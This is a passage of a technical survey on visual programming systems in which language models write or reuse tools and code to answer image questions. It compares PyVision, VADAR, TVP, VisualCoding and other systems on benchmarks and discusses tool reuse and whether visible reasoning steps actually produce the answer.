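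The two papers agree about what ViperGPT does, and Su and colleagues also describe its API as predefined. They differ because Zhao and colleagues count the parts that a program calls, which ViperGPT is given, while Su and colleagues count what the program does as a whole. One of Su and colleagues' examples is finding all the red circles that are larger than the average circle. A program can do this without a supplied function for the whole task by combining a circle finder with a loop and a comparison, so the operation is new even though it is made of existing parts.

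Several later papers follow Zhao and colleagues. Liu and colleagues write that VisProg and ViperGPT compose modules while PyVision constructs tools, and *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs* draws a similar contrast. That paper also says OpenThinkIMG writes its own tools, as PyVision does, but Su and colleagues describe OpenThinkIMG as calling external vision tools.

Counting the supplied parts has a weakness, because PyVision has them too, in Python's scientific and image libraries. Wang and colleagues point out that what counts as a tool depends on the starting point, which may or may not include such libraries. ViperGPT looks static and PyVision dynamic if a detector in an API counts as a tool but an edge finder in a library is just part of Python, even though the detector and the edge finder are both functions that somebody else wrote.

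One test for module generation is whether the model has defined something callable, which doesn't require choosing a starting point. By this test, VisProg can't generate modules, ViperGPT can but rarely does in its published examples, and PyVision does for some questions.

### PyVision

PyVision is the clearest case of tools made for one question, because its developers supply no vision functions of their own. The VLM receives the question and the image, which is also available in Python as `image_clue_0`. It writes code, a separate process runs it, and any printed text or plotted images go back to the VLM. This repeats until the VLM gives an answer.

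In one example, the VLM had to count the nested squares in a picture. It used an edge finder from the scikit-image library, which returned ten outlines. The VLM reasoned that each square has an inner and an outer edge, printed the lengths of the outlines as a check, and correctly answered five.

To find out what kinds of tools the models wrote, Zhao and colleagues grouped similar pieces of code automatically and then inspected the groups.

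| Kind of tool | Examples |
|---|---|
| Basic image processing | cropping, rotating, increasing contrast |
| Advanced image processing | separating objects from the background, locating them, reading text |
| Marks and sketches | dots on objects already counted, lines through a maze |
| Measurement and statistics | areas, lengths, brightness histograms |
| One-off operations | subtracting one picture from another to spot the differences |

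Many of these tools are not modules under the working test. The published contrast tool is a function, `enhance_contrast(img)`, that later code can call, but the cropping tool is a line that cuts out a rectangle with fixed coordinates around an advertising board in one photograph. The tool for reading text loads EasyOCR, which is pretrained, so PyVision sometimes relies on ready-made vision models, although the paper contrasts it with systems that do.

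The table compares each model's accuracy when reasoning in prose with its accuracy in PyVision.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 in PyVision | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 in PyVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* (finding small details) | 68.1% | 75.9% | 56.5% | 56.8% |
| VLMsAreBlind-mini (simple shapes) | 67.1% | 69.7% | 48.1% | 79.2% |
| VisualPuzzles | 44.9% | 47.4% | 42.7% | 51.0% |
| MathVista | 69.9% | 71.7% | 71.4% | 76.2% |
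| MathVision-mini | 46.4% | 48.7% | 48.0% | 51.3% |
| MMMU (questions from many subjects) | 71.9% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 74.6% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that PyVision amplifies what a model already does well. For example, GPT-4.1 was better than Claude at finding small details, and it gained 7.8 points on V\* while Claude gained 0.3. But the largest gain in the table doesn't fit this explanation. Claude started 19 points behind GPT-4.1 on VLMsAreBlind-mini and gained 31.1 points, while GPT-4.1 gained 2.6. Claude also wrote code more often, which may account for some of the difference.

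These results don't show whether writing tools is better than receiving them, because the baseline models had no tools. On V\*, more than 83% of the tools were for cropping, which a single supplied function could have done.

### PyVision-RL

*PyVision-RL* comes closer to answering that question. It trains the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write its own tools and compares it with models trained from the same base to use supplied tools.

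Training begins with 7,000 worked examples that GPT-4.1 produced in PyVision. Reinforcement learning follows, and here earlier projects had run into a problem called interaction collapse, in which models gradually stop using tools. The reward therefore includes a bonus for each of the $n_{\text{tc}}$ tool calls, but only if the answer is correct:

$$R=R_{\text{acc}}+0.1\,n_{\text{tc}}\,\mathbf{1}\{R_{\text{acc}}=1\}$$

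A correct answer earns 1.4 with four calls and 1.1 with one. A wrong answer earns nothing.

The bonus can penalize a correct answer for being short. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average for its group, so if three attempts earn 1.4 and a short, correct one earns 1.1, the short one has an advantage of −0.225. In a group with rewards of 1.4, 1.1, 0 and 0, the same answer has an advantage of +0.475. The penalty is less common because training keeps the groups whose rewards vary most, and these tend to mix right and wrong answers.

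Without the bonus, the number of tool calls fell quickly and stayed low. Accuracy was slightly higher at first but fell behind after about 500 training steps.

The table shows some of the results for images. All the trained models started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Model | Tools | V\* | MathVerse | WeMath | TIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | none | 78.5% | 45.6% | 34.6% | 16.0% |
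| DeepEyes | supplied | 85.6% | 47.3% | 38.9% | 17.3% |
| Mini-o3 | supplied | 88.2% | – | – | – |
| DeepEyes-v2 | written in Python | 81.8% | 52.7% | 38.1% | – |
| PyVision-Image | written in Python | 88.7% | 55.8% | 47.7% | 19.8% |

On V\*, PyVision-Image was only half a point ahead of Mini-o3, and five other models that wrote Python scored lower than both Mini-o3 and DeepEyes. Writing its own tools seems to give a model little advantage when the task mostly requires zooming in. PyVision-Image had a larger lead in mathematics, where it is harder to predict which operations a question will need. The models also had different training data, so their tools may not explain all of these differences.

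TIR-Bench, which requires several rounds of tool use, remained difficult for a model of this size. An agent using the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 62.9% in Liu and colleagues' tests on part of the benchmark.

PyVision-Video lets the model write code to choose which video frames it sees. It loads the whole video into Python but gives the model no frames at first. If the question is about the second half, the model can sample frames only from there. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial questions about videos, it scored 44.0% with about 5,000 visual tokens per question. The base model scored 38.0% with evenly spaced frames and about 45,000 tokens. VITAL, which has a supplied tool for clipping videos, scored 41.8%. SpaceR, which doesn't choose its own frames, scored 45.6% but used about 25,000 tokens.

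### Flexibility and tested parts

A tool written for one question can fit that question exactly, but nobody has tested the tool. To count the buildings in a satellite image, PyVision wrote code that separates bright pixels from dark ones and counts the bright regions larger than 1,000 pixels. A comment next to the threshold reads "Adjust as needed for urban scale". The code could miss a building with a dark roof or count two adjoining buildings as one. A pretrained building detector would also make mistakes, but its developers could measure them on labelled images beforehand.

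A system can also test new tools while it is answering. In *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), a model writes, checks and improves its tools while solving scientific problems. The paper acknowledges that this takes more time and computation than choosing an existing tool, and suggests predicting which questions need a new one.

Reusing tools may work better than tailoring new ones to each problem. Wang and colleagues compared CREATOR, which writes new tools for each problem, with TroVE, which builds up reusable tools as it works. On mathematics problems, CREATOR raised accuracy by 4.5 points and TroVE by 21.0. On table problems, the gains were 0.0 and 12.0. CREATOR also used about three to five times as many tokens per problem. The two methods differ in other ways, so reuse may not fully explain these results.

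Writing more code for sub-questions doesn't necessarily help. When Ge and colleagues selected prompt examples that resembled each question, their model used recursion much more often, but its overall accuracy did not improve.

Freely written Python also brings practical risks. *PyVision-RL* warns that a model's code could damage files on the computer that runs it, and *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs* points out that such code can break when software libraries change.

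The case for generated modules is strongest in calculation. The SpatialClaw tests in the previous section suggest that a model can write many of the calculations it needs but can't easily replace a trained vision model with a few lines of code.

### What is fixed and what is made

The table applies the working test to the main systems. None of them creates new trained weights while answering a question.

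| System | Fixed before deployment | New for each question | When a model writes callable modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module networks (Andreas and colleagues) | modules and their weights | layout | never |
| VisProg | 20 modules | layout and program text | never |
| AdaReasoner (Song and colleagues) | tools, apart from any that people add later | sequence of calls | never |
| ViperGPT (Surís and colleagues) | API and vision models | program text | during an answer, but only if the program defines a helper function |
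| *GENOME* | starting modules and those written from training examples | program text | before deployment |
| Dynamic-SAGE | basic tools and model-written combinations of them | sequence of calls | before deployment |
| VisualCoding (Liu and colleagues) | one solver for each suitable puzzle family | usually nothing, unless a general agent takes over | before deployment |
| VADAR | basic tools | program text | after reading a batch of questions, before answering any |
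| *Transductive Visual Programming* | basic tools | program text | after solving earlier problems |
| Recursive programs (Ge and colleagues) | API and vision models | program text and functions for sub-questions | during an answer |
| SpatialClaw (Cho and colleagues) | seven groups of tools and Python libraries | code cells | during an answer, if a cell defines a function |
| PyVision (Zhao and colleagues) and *PyVision-RL* | Python and its libraries | code written step by step | during an answer, if the code defines a function |

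## Generated modules that are kept and reused

The function `gap` measured two distances in one photograph and was discarded once the question was answered. The model would have to write it again for the next question about furniture. A tool library keeps such functions so that later programs can call them as they would call a supplied detector.

### How a function enters a library

A stored function needs inputs that can change. `gap(a, b)` works on any two sets of points, but PyVision's line for cropping one photograph at fixed coordinates is no use on another. The function also needs an entry like those in ViperGPT's API specification. For `gap`, the entry might begin:

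```
def gap(a, b):
    """Returns the shortest distance between two objects.
    a, b: lists of 3D points, in metres."""
```

The top line is the signature, which gives the function's name and inputs. The text below it is the docstring. Both go into the prompt for the next question. The model then has to recognize that the function fits and call it with the right inputs.

Storing a function also spreads its mistakes. If `gap` measured from centre to centre, every program that called it would make the same error. A system therefore needs to check a function before storing it, and the available checks depend on when the model writes the function. If the model writes it before answering any questions, the system can use only the questions and perhaps some labelled examples to check it, whereas later it can also use programs that have already run.

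### Early libraries for text and games

The idea of keeping and reusing generated modules is older than language models that write Python. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) traces it to systems such as DreamCoder, which alternated between solving tasks and compressing recurring code into a growing library.

In 2023, LATM had a language model write one helper function for each kind of task, so the method did not have to be worked out again. CREATOR had a model write a general tool and then call it with the details of the problem, but the model wrote new tools for every problem. Voyager, an agent that explores Minecraft, built up a collection of reusable functions as it played.

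TroVE (2024) builds a library of helper functions while working through a stream of problems without known answers. It makes 15 attempts at each problem. Five don't use the library, five write a new helper function, and five use a stored one. TroVE then picks the most common answer among the programs that run, and breaks ties by choosing the shortest program. It also prunes the library periodically.

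### Modules tested on labelled examples

*GENOME* applied the idea to questions about images. It starts with VisProg's hand-written modules and a set of training examples with known answers (300 for GQA). For each example, a language model checks whether the existing modules are enough. If they aren't, it specifies a new one, such as `COMPARE_ATTRIBUTE(IMAGE, BOX0, BOX1, ATTR)`, which compares an attribute of two objects.

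The model then writes several versions of the module, and the system runs them on the training examples. The system adds any error messages to the prompt, and the model tries again. A version enters the library only if it passes a large enough share of the tests.

Accuracy depended heavily on how many examples the modules were learned from. On 800 examples from RefCOCO, the object-finding test, accuracy was 62.3% without any new modules. It fell to 49.4% with modules learned from 10 examples, probably because they fitted those few cases too closely. It rose to 67.0% with 50 examples and 67.1% with 100.

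Modules learned on GQA and RefCOCO also helped with other tasks. In image editing, human judges accepted 55.3% of *GENOME*'s results and 16.7% of VisProg's. But the test had only 50 instructions, which the researchers collected themselves. Their published examples contain wording that required the new modules, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary editing requests.

Reuse across similar puzzles worked less well. In Raven's matrices, the task is to choose the picture that completes a pattern. *GENOME* learned a solver from puzzles with a single figure in the centre and scored 80.1% on that type. The same solver scored 67.6% when the figures were side by side and 69.1% when one was above the other.

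### Functions proposed from unanswered questions

Labelled examples are expensive for questions about distances and sizes in three dimensions. *Visual Agentic AI for Spatial Reasoning with a Dynamic API* (Marsili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes VADAR, a system that does not need them. A language model receives 15 questions, without answers or pictures, and proposes signatures and docstrings for functions that might help with similar questions. The model then writes the code for these functions in response to a second prompt.

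On CLEVR, the new functions build on four supplied ones: `loc` finds objects, `vqa` queries GPT-4o about an object's attributes, `depth` estimates an object's distance from the camera, and `same_object` checks whether two points lie on the same object. New functions can also call each other, so the order in which the model writes them matters. In the paper's example, the model proposes `get_color`, `find_objects_by_color`, `count_objects_left_of` and `is_left_of`, in that order.

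| Step | Function the model writes | Result of a test run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_color` | passes |
| 2 | `find_objects_by_color`, which calls `get_color` | passes |
| 3 | `count_objects_left_of`, which calls `is_left_of` | stops, because `is_left_of` doesn't exist yet |
| 4 | `is_left_of` | passes |
| 5 | `count_objects_left_of` again | passes |

This order is called depth-first: when a function depends on one that is missing, the model writes the missing one before going on. The two functions might look like this:

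```
def is_left_of(image, x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2):
    return x_1 < x_2

def count_objects_left_of(image, ref_x, ref_y):
    count = 0
    for x, y in loc(image, "objects"):
        if same_object(image, x, y, ref_x, ref_y):
            continue
        if is_left_of(image, x, y, ref_x, ref_y):
            count += 1
    return count
```

VADAR abandons a function after five errors. The test runs use placeholder inputs and catch only errors that stop Python. If the model had written `x_1 > x_2` in `is_left_of`, the function would still have passed, and `count_objects_left_of` would have counted the objects on the right.

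Marsili and colleagues argue that writing functions such as `is_left_of` in advance prevents mistakes. When their model wrote each program from scratch, it often used depth to decide whether one object was to the left of another. Every program that calls a correct `is_left_of` avoids this error.

The model had human help in building the library. The prompts in the supplement to *Visual Agentic AI for Spatial Reasoning with a Dynamic API* include hand-written sample functions, and one of them, `objects_left`, does nearly everything needed for `count_objects_left_of`. For photographs, the prompt also includes definitions. For example, it defines an object's real size as its size in pixels times its depth.

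The table shows accuracy on 1,155 CLEVR questions.

| System | Numerical answers | Yes/no | Multiple choice | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisProg | 16.7% | 48.4% | 28.3% | 31.2% |
| ViperGPT | 20.5% | 43.4% | 13.4% | 26.2% |
| VADAR | 53.3% | 65.3% | 40.8% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o alone | 52.3% | 63.0% | 60.0% | 58.4% |

VADAR scored about twice as high as ViperGPT but lower than GPT-4o, which it uses both to write programs and to inspect objects. Its deficit against GPT-4o came entirely from multiple-choice questions. The lead over ViperGPT doesn't isolate the effect of the library, because ViperGPT used GPT-3.5 to write its programs, which suited it better, and is designed to use different vision models. But better vision can't explain the whole lead, because VADAR was also well ahead in a test, described in a later section, that gave both systems perfect vision.

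A more direct test of the library used 100 CLEVR questions. A model that wrote programs without a library scored 60.7%, and one with a library scored 64.0%. Adding sample functions and written tips to the prompts raised this to 66.7%. The paper credits the library with the full six points, but the library alone added only 3.3. VADAR's score on the larger CLEVR set had a standard deviation of 2.9 points between runs, so a 3.3-point gain on 100 questions could be chance.

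The library took about a minute to write and had to be written only once, while writing and running a program took about 42 seconds for every question.

### Functions abstracted from solved problems

VADAR's model has to predict which functions will be useful. *Transductive Visual Programming* (December 2025) describes a system, TVP, that solves some problems before it creates new functions. It starts from the same kinds of basic tools as VADAR and keeps two libraries, one of solved examples and one of functions.

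1. For each question, GPT-4o receives up to three similar solved examples and writes four candidate programs.
2. GPT-4o also scores the programs that run, from 1 to 10, after comparing the code and the result with the picture. The best one joins the example library if it scores above 8.5.
3. When at least four similar questions have solutions that follow the same pattern, another model writes a function for that pattern.
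4. The model rewrites the old programs to call the new function. Every rewritten program must run, and at least 85% must give results that match the old ones or that GPT-4o accepts as equally good.
5. TVP merges functions that do nearly the same thing, and the merged function has to pass the same tests.

Over three passes through Omni3D-Bench, a set of 501 questions about sizes and positions in photographs, TVP created 61 functions and merged them down to 11. Several questions, such as how many cabinets would equal the combined height of a sofa and a TV, led to a function that computes ratios of heights. Later versions of this function could also compare widths and select which objects to include.

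TVP never uses correct answers, so its checks depend on GPT-4o judging programs it wrote itself. If several accepted programs share a mistake, a function based on them could contain it too.

| System | Accuracy on Omni3D-Bench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 27.2% |
| VADAR | 29.9% |
| TVP with solved examples but no function library | 31.7% |
| TVP | 33.3% |

The function library added 1.6 points, or eight questions out of 501. TVP beat VADAR even without the library, so more than half of its lead must come from other features, such as the solved examples, the four candidates and the repeated passes. The library seemed to become more useful as it grew. TVP's score rose from 31.3% to 33.3% over the three passes, while the version without the library stayed almost level. On the hardest questions, TVP went from 4.5 points behind that version to 6.7 points ahead.

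Programs also became simpler. The median number of separate paths through the code fell from three to one. This measure counts only the code left in the program, so it necessarily falls when loops and conditions move into a library function.

These scores aren't comparable with those in the VADAR paper, which reports 40.4% for VADAR and 42.9% for GPT-4o on the same benchmark, because questions that ask for a measurement, which are more than half of the total, are scored differently. The VADAR paper gives partial credit for these, so an answer that is 22% too large earns 0.6 of a point. In TVP's total, an answer must be within 10% of the correct value to earn credit, so the same answer earns nothing.

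TVP's libraries also helped on 256 questions from other spatial reasoning benchmarks. TVP scored 52.3% without adding anything to the libraries, compared with 42.6% for GPT-4o and 32.8% for VADAR, which wrote new functions for these questions. The test did not include a version of TVP with only the examples, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the functions.

### One solver for a whole family

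VisualCoding stores complete solvers instead of parts. Liu and colleagues tested it on 69 families of puzzles and visual questions, with 1,474 labelled examples for training. For each family, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a program that returns an answer along with diagnostics, such as how clearly it detected a repeating pattern in the picture. The model revises the program after each round of tests, using a record of what its earlier changes fixed and broke.

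The system then learns when to trust the program. It looks for a rule $g$, based on the diagnostics, that accepts as many of the program's answers as possible while keeping a minimum level of precision $\tau$:

$$\max_g\; n(g)\qquad\text{such that}\qquad r(g)/n(g)\ge\tau$$

Here $n(g)$ is the number of training answers that the rule accepts, and $r(g)$ is how many of those are correct. Suppose a maze solver is right on 23 of 30 training mazes, including 19 of the 20 where it detected a strong grid pattern. A rule that accepts only those 20 has a precision of 95%, which meets the stricter of the system's two standards. A less precise program can still qualify if it clearly beats the general agent in training, but every program must cover at least half of the training examples.

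The program and its rule are then frozen. When the rule accepts an answer to a new question, VisualCoding returns it without passing it through a language model; otherwise, a general agent answers. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as that agent, only 27 of the 69 families used a program. Most of the others got written advice drawn from earlier attempts.

VisualCoding raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 66.8% with ordinary tools to 76.1%. The best competing method, XSkill, which gives the agent written guidance from earlier attempts, reached 71.7%. The solvers helped the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite more, raising its accuracy from 43.4% to 68.6%.

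Much of the gain comes from a few regular puzzles. Jigsaw accuracy rose from 5% to 95%, which accounts for 72 of the roughly 100 additional correct answers on TIR-Bench. The solver compares colours along the pieces' edges and searches for the best complete layout, which the agent tried to do by eye.

A frozen solver can also keep using a bad method. In one family of the MIRA benchmark, the solver answered all 17 test questions in place of the agent and got 4 right, while the agent alone had got 9. MIRA has only about nine training examples per family, and with a similar number, *GENOME* performed worse than it did with no new modules.

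| System | When the model writes the code | Correct answers needed? | Check before storing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GENOME* | before deployment, from training examples | yes | share of training examples passed |
| VADAR | after reading 15 questions | no | runs without a Python error |
| TroVE | while solving each problem | no | none on first storing, but later pruning |
| TVP | after solving similar problems | no | old programs still work when rewritten |
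| VisualCoding | before deployment, from training examples | yes | accuracy and coverage on training examples |

### How often programs use the library

Higher accuracy doesn't prove that a system reuses its functions. As Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) point out in *Library Learning Doesn't*, a strong model can ignore a useless library and solve the problem from first principles. Counting how often later programs call functions stored by earlier ones tests reuse directly.

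The TVP paper found that 94.2% of VADAR's programs still relied on the basic tools VADAR started with. Those programs may also have called generated functions. A program that has to find a chair, for example, needs the basic tool `loc` unless a stored function finds the chair for it. With TVP's own library, 36.3% of programs used only abstracted functions, which is a much larger share than with VADAR but still a minority.

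Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found far less reuse in two systems for mathematics. One of them, LEGO-Prover, turns proofs in ordinary English into formal proofs that a computer can check, and stores lemmas (small proved statements) for use in later proofs. Its published records show that it had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 appeared in the prompts for the successful final attempts. Only one was copied word for word into two solutions. Searching for just the lemmas' names raised the count to six.

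They also reran TroVE on 3,201 competition-style problems from the MATH dataset. The final libraries contained 15 functions, not counting imports of standard packages. Correct solutions reused two of them, `is_prime` twice and `is_perfect_square` once.

LEGO-Prover's designers had anticipated part of this objection, writing that many lemmas can't be reused directly but are helpful as examples to adapt. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, tested that claim by measuring how much of a lemma's text reappears, in the same order, in a finished proof. If 12 of a lemma's 16 words and symbols reappear in order, the score is 75%.

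Proofs shared more text with lemmas from the prompt than with similar lemmas that the system had written but not put in the prompt, so the model was adapting the lemmas it was given. The difference disappeared when the researchers counted only lemmas that shared text with two different proofs, so the model typically used each lemma in only one proof.

### Gains at equal computation

If the systems seldom reuse anything, something else must explain their published gains. Building a library takes extra calls to a language model, and more attempts at a problem raise accuracy even without a library.

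TroVE reported 20% on MATH, compared with 12% for the same model without a library. When Sesterhenn and colleagues gave the plain model 15 attempts, as many as TroVE used, it scored 24%. They also found that TroVE's code, contrary to its paper, took a vote within each group of five attempts and then chose among the three winners. This method can reject the most common answer. If the right answer gets two votes in every group and a different wrong answer gets three in each, the right answer loses all three groups despite having the most votes overall. Counting all 15 votes together raised TroVE to 25%, one point above the plain model and within the range of chance.

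This weakens the comparison in the previous section, where TroVE gained far more than CREATOR on mathematics and reuse seemed a plausible reason. Preliminary results from Sesterhenn and colleagues suggest the same for questions about tables.

LEGO-Prover's advantage also depended on using more computation. Each of its attempts used about six times as much as one by Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler system that writes the formal proof directly. With o3-mini, it used 14 times as much. The table gives the share of problems solved. GPT-4o and o3-mini ran on samples of the test set, so their rows can't be compared with each other.

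| Model | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

Removing reuse altogether did little harm. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave each problem its own library in 2024, LEGO-Prover solved one fewer of 12 problems. TroVE did better in three of four subjects, and significantly better in two, when it made all 15 of its attempts without importing stored functions.

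TVP's gain is somewhat better supported. Its version without functions also wrote four candidates per question and made three passes, so extra attempts can't explain the 1.6-point gain. But building the functions took further model calls, and the gain amounts to only eight questions.

### Why stored functions go unused

One explanation is that the test problems had little in common. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect this is true of MATH, whose questions are varied and whose shared steps are mostly in Python's libraries already. Testing for a prime takes one line with a standard package, so writing an `is_prime` function for reuse saves almost no work. They caution that their results don't show that the systems are unable to learn a library of reusable functions. Both TroVE studies also used a small model from 2023, CodeLlama with 7 billion parameters. A stronger model might write better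 functions or recognize more chances to use them.

TVP's functions were used more on Omni3D-Bench, possibly because its questions repeatedly ask about ratios and sizes, which no standard package computes from a photograph.

A model may also fail to use a function that would have helped. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro the same finished solvers in several forms, keeping everything else unchanged. The table shows accuracy on each full benchmark.

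| What the agent receives | TIR-Bench | MIRA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools only | 62.9% | 37.2% |
| The solver's method described in words | 69.4% | 44.4% |
| The solver as code that it may call | 73.2% | 44.9% |
| The solver's answer, which it may accept or change | 75.5% | 45.5% |
| Nothing, because the solver's answer is returned directly | 76.3% | 47.1% |

In one MIRA family, about mirrored clocks, the agent called the supplied program on only 10% of questions, although running the program directly answered them all correctly. On TIR-Bench, even when the agent had the program's answer, it changed ten correct answers to wrong ones and corrected four wrong ones. Each condition had a single attempt per question, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain, but the conditions rank in the same order on both benchmarks.

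Returning the answer directly keeps functions from being neglected, because the model no longer chooses whether to use them. It works only when the system knows which family a question belongs to and has labelled examples from that family. It also doesn't require functions to work together, so a jigsaw solver can be reused on a thousand jigsaws without ever being a step in a program for another kind of question.

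## Whether the visible steps produce the answer

Ke and colleagues list transparency among the main reasons for reasoning in explicit steps, but a system can show steps that did not produce its answer. For example, an agent that receives a VisualCoding solver's output and is allowed to change it can show the solver's work but take its answer from somewhere else. A system is faithful if its visible steps produced the answer, and detecting this takes special tests.

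### Readable, correct and faithful steps

Faithful steps are easy to confuse with readable or correct ones. Suppose a system is counting the dogs in a photograph of three dogs. It misses the one under a table, lists the other two and answers "two". The list is wrong but faithful, because it produced the answer. A second system lists all three dogs and answers "three", but would have answered "three" for any picture of a park. Its list is correct and just as easy to read, but unfaithful.

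Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes this definition and warns that an explanation can fall short by including reasons that played no part in the prediction or by leaving out reasons that did.

The basic test is to change an intermediate result and check whether the answer changes as it should. If someone deletes a dog from each list, the first system's answer falls to "one", while the second system's answer stays at "three". *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the same idea for written reasoning. Information should flow from the prompt $P$ through the written steps $C$ to the answer $A$, with no shortcut from $P$ to $A$:

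$$P\rightarrow C\rightarrow A$$

The steps are necessary if changing them changes the answer, sufficient if they determine it, and complete if they capture everything in the prompt that affects it.

### A find module that also filters

A module can affect the answer without doing what its name suggests. A model might use the program `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))` to answer "How many black dogs are there?" about a photograph of two black dogs and a white one.

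| | Modules that match their names | `find` does the work of `filter` |
|---|---|---|
| `find[dogs]` returns | all three dogs | the two black dogs |
| `filter[black]` returns | the two black dogs | whatever it receives |
| Answer | 2 | 2 |
| Answer if someone replaces the output of `find` with all three dogs | 2 | 3 |

Joint training scores only the final answer, so it does not favor the first network. Sharing modules across questions should train `find` to perform only its own step, but networks built on models such as BERT represent each word by numbers that depend on the whole sentence. The numbers for "dogs" in "black dogs" also carry information about "black", so `find[dogs]` can return only the black dogs for this question and still return all the dogs for "How many dogs are there?"

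In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues measured how far modules' outputs differ from what their names describe. They annotated by hand what each module should return for 536 examples from NLVR2, the test of statements about two photographs, and 215 questions from DROP, the reading test. They also supplied correct programs, so bad layouts couldn't lower the scores.

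In the image network, each module gives every candidate box a probability. The researchers compared the boxes with probabilities above 0.5 to the hand-drawn ones and calculated an F1 score. The highest possible score was 0.89 rather than 1, because some hand-drawn boxes had no matching candidate.

| Version | Accuracy | Agreement with annotations (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Single model (LXMERT) | 71.7% | – |
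| `count` uses image features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| `count` adds up the probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| `count` also allows for overlapping and unlikely boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with `find` and `filter` pretrained on labelled boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with each module's words isolated from the rest of the sentence, but no pretraining | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

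The most accurate module network was the least faithful. Its `count` module had access to the image, so it could do the finding and filtering itself. In one case, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, yet `count` returned the right number. A `count` module that only adds up probabilities can't bypass the earlier steps in this way, but it can give a wrong count by adding many small probabilities, such as counting one dog from twenty boxes that each have a 5% chance of containing one.

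Isolating the words prevents the kind of leak described above. In one example, `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas in a picture, presumably because it was searching for llamas that were eating. It found them once the words were isolated.

A low score can mean either that a module does another module's job or that it is bad at its own. `find` averaged 0.71 for dogs but 0.05 for safety pins, which may be hard to detect. Replacing module outputs, as in the dog example, could separate the two cases, but Subramanian and colleagues compared outputs only with annotations.

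For text, they measured how much attention $P(s_i)$ a module gave to each of the $N$ stretches of text that it should have selected:

$$I=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(s_i)$$

A lower faithfulness score is better. A stretch of text that receives half the attention adds 0.7 to the score, and one that receives a thousandth adds 6.9. Training the modules that find numbers and dates on examples of correct output lowered the score from 11.2 to 6.5 and raised answer F1 slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Without the modules for sorting and comparing, the score was 8.4, because `find[touchdown]` then also selected the longest touchdown. In a network trained without example programs, removing the catch-all `extract-answer` module improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 but reduced answer F1 from 63.5 to 60.8.

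More faithful modules didn't always handle new combinations better. On images, the least faithful network tended to generalize best. On text, though, supervising the modules helped a network trained on questions about maximums answer questions about minimums. With correct programs in both training and testing, its score rose from 32.3 to 78.3 F1.

Making the reasoning exact doesn't ensure that the steps mean what they appear to mean. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes "reasoning shortcuts", in which a system that combines learned concepts with symbolic rules gets the right answers from concepts with unintended meanings. In many tasks, the training answers aren't enough to determine the right concepts.

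### What an interpreter guarantees

ViperGPT avoids joint training by using pretrained modules. Once its program $z$ has run and the modules have returned the outputs $o_1,\ldots,o_n$, the answer follows from the code:

$$y=\phi(z,o_1,\ldots,o_n)$$

Anyone can change the output of one line, rerun the remaining lines and get the answer the code computes from that change. Surís and colleagues' claim of faithfulness "by construction" is correct to this extent. But running the code doesn't show why the language model wrote this program or why the detector returned a particular box. If the program just prints an answer the model has already worked out, there are no intermediate results to change.

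The program may also misrepresent the question and still return the right answer. In an example from the supplement to *ViUniT* (2025), the question is "Are there any plastic tables in the picture?" The program searches for "plastic" and for "table", and answers yes if it finds either. This is correct when there is a plastic table, but the program also answers yes when the picture shows only a wooden table or a plastic chair.

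Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, designed ViUniT to catch such programs by testing them on other pictures:

1. A language model reads the question and writes descriptions of possible pictures, each with the answer that a correct program should return.
2. The system selects five descriptions that cover the possible answers and otherwise differ as much as possible.
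3. An image generator turns the descriptions into pictures.
4. Five candidate programs run on the five pictures, and the program with the best score answers the original question.

The "plastic" or "table" program answered yes to all five test pictures and was right on three. The winning program looked for tables, checked whether they were plastic, and passed every test. But it was also flawed, because its loop checked the whole picture once for each table instead of examining each table individually.

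Two experienced Python programmers graded 100 programs that had given right answers on GQA. They rated 77% as fully correct when the system wrote one program per question, and 86% when it used the tests to choose from five. These figures are uncertain because the graders often disagreed (their agreement was 0.24 and 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and because "fully correct" included programs that both had graded as only partially correct. The paper's abstract also reports that 33% of programs behind right answers were incorrect, while the detailed evaluation implies 23%. Annotators judged only 75% of the tests correct.

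The effect on accuracy depends on what happens when a program crashes. The table gives average accuracy on GQA and two tests of matching pictures to captions.

| Program writer and treatment of crashes | One program | Most common answer of five | Best of five on the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, a crash counts as wrong | 35.1% | 43.3% | 48.7% |
| CodeLlama, a single model answers after a crash | 48.3% | 49.1% | 48.7% |
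| CodeGemma, a crash counts as wrong | 41.3% | 45.5% | 50.6% |
| CodeGemma, a single model answers after a crash | 47.4% | 48.3% | 50.6% |

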